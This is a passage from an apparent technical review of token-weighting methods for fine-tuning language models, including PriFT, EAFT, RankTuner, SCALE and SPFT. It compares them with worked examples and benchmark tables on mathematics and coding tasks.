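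A second version, PriFT-mass, corrects the bias of raw probability toward positions where the next token is obvious, as in punctuation and standard phrases. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the demonstrated one, and trains on the demonstrated token only if the sum is at least 0.5. If four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, PriFT-mass would train on the second, whose sum is 0.6, but not on the third, whose sum is 0.3.

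The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath. The last column is the share of problems that at least one of 16 responses solved.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.0 | 64.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.5 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 35.9 | 53.9 |
| Anchored fine-tuning | 35.9 | 60.9 |
| PriFT, raw probability | 39.7 | 68.6 |
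| PriFT-mass | 40.7 | 69.6 |

DFT and the raw-probability version of PriFT use the same formula and differ only in which copy of the model computes the probability. That change alone raised the result in the last column by almost 15 points.

The wider range of solutions is useful if reinforcement learning follows. On another model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score after the same reinforcement learning was 39.6 percent with DFT, 42.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and 47.7 percent with PriFT-mass. DFT had started well ahead of ordinary fine-tuning but had less room to improve. The raw-probability version still depends on an informative prior, and *PriFT* leaves tasks with weak prior knowledge to future work.

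### Is an unlikely token noise or new knowledge?

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that probability alone is not enough to judge whether a token is worth learning, because a model can give a token a low probability for two reasons. Its prediction may be spread over many tokens (high entropy), in which case the token is worth learning, or concentrated on a different token (low entropy). They call the second case a *confident conflict* and blame it for much of the general ability that models lose in fine-tuning. When they left out the tokens in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy, the decline in general ability nearly disappeared.

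EAFT weights each demonstrated token by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.05. If one other token has the remaining 0.95, the weight is about 0.07. If 19 others have 0.05 each, the weight is 1. DFT would give the token a weight of 0.05 in both cases.

Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 mathematics solutions written by a much larger model. The table gives the models' average scores on mathematics and general tests.

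| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

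EAFT kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and lost less elsewhere. DFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics on all three models. But DFT did better than EAFT on NuminaMath, where *PriFT* measured 35.9 percent for DFT and 23.1 percent for EAFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Evidently, the dataset can matter more than the choice of weight.

In *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat confident conflicts, where the model is confident but the demonstrated token is unlikely, as serious model errors that training should correct. Their method, RankTuner, weights each demonstrated token by comparing its rank among the model's predictions with the rank expected from the model's uncertainty. A token ranked eighth gets a weight of about 1.5 if the expected rank is 1.2, and 1 if the expected rank is 8. EAFT, by contrast, would nearly ignore the token in the first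 case.

Both methods improved on their baselines, and the model's predictions cannot show which view is right for a given token. RankTuner's noise test illustrates the difficulty. Its developers inserted noise into the training text and measured how much of it fell in the tenth of tokens that each rule emphasized most. A rule based on entropy alone caught 55 percent of the noise, one based on probability alone caught 40 percent, and RankTuner caught 26 percent. A random choice would have caught 10 percent.

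Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, add that a positive weight can weaken or strengthen the push toward a demonstrated token but cannot reverse it, even when the token is a bad one to learn. Their method, SCALE, therefore completes ordinary fine-tuning first and freezes the result. It then learns a factor for each token and each part of the network that sets how much of the fine-tuning change to apply. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the change, a factor above 1 strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses it.

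SCALE chooses the factors that make the model's predictions most certain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.6 percent in mathematics with SCALE, 6.1 points more than with DFT. However, the same paper's analysis of a two-answer case shows that greater certainty helps only if the right answer is already more probable. If the wrong answer is more probable, the procedure strengthens it, a weakness SCALE shares with sharpening.

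### Weights that use the answer

Hu and colleagues bring in information about success. Their method, Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), also takes its weights from an untouched copy of the model, but shows that copy the correct final answer along with the problem. The model in training sees only the problem. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a token equals its ordinary probability under the untouched copy, multiplied by

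P(answer | solution so far, including this token) / P(answer | solution so far, without it).

If a token has a probability of 0.3 and raises the chance of reaching the answer from 0.4 to 0.6, its weight is 0.45. A fluent step that lowers that chance loses weight, which neither DFT nor PriFT can achieve directly.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SPFT averaged 42.7 percent, compared with 38.7 for PriFT and 35.9 for DFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SPFT scored 47.8 and PriFT 48.6, although a variant that trains only on tokens whose weights are above the average for their solution reached 49.7. Updating the informed copy during training lowered the 1.5B model's average from 32.9 to 29.8, which again favors frozen weights.

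For programming, the untouched copy is given a short description of the algorithm instead of the full reference code, which would reveal the exact wording. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, this method averaged 59.7 percent on four tests, compared with 58.0 for PriFT and 49.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

SPFT is no longer label-free, because it requires a known answer. Hu and colleagues take this answer from the final line of the worked solution, which is reasonable if the solutions are correct. In a mixture of good and bad solutions, the same procedure would favor the steps that lead to each solution's own answer, including wrong answers. Separating good solutions from bad ones would require answers from a source more reliable than the demonstrations.

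### Do the weights reject wrong solutions?

DFT, the anchored loss, PriFT, EAFT, RankTuner and SCALE all compute their weights without judgments of quality, but some of the experiments used data that had already been filtered for quality. Diao and colleagues kept only solutions with correct answers. At Writer, a model compared each attempted task with a reference answer, and a panel of two models then reviewed those that passed, so the procedure as a whole relied on labels. These experiments therefore test how the weights affect learning from good demonstrations, not whether they can pick out the good demonstrations from a mixture.

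Experiments by Yu, Liang and colleagues come closer to that problem. They sampled 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems and separated the 22,222 with correct answers from the 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained four models on each group with both losses. The table shows their average accuracy across the four models.

| Training solutions | Log loss | −p loss | Advantage of −p |
|---|---|---|---|
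| Correct answers | 34.4 | 36.0 | 1.6 |
| Wrong answers | 33.5 | 35.2 | 1.8 |

The advantage of the −p loss was almost the same on wrong solutions as on correct ones, which suggests that it doesn't work mainly by rejecting mistakes. Wrong solutions also did surprisingly little harm with either loss, probably because most contained a local slip in otherwise sound reasoning. Such a slip affects only a few tokens out of more than a thousand, so weighting has little to remove. The result might be different for demonstrators who reason badly throughout, but their errors would also be more consistent, and a model that learned them would soon give them higher probability and so more weight.
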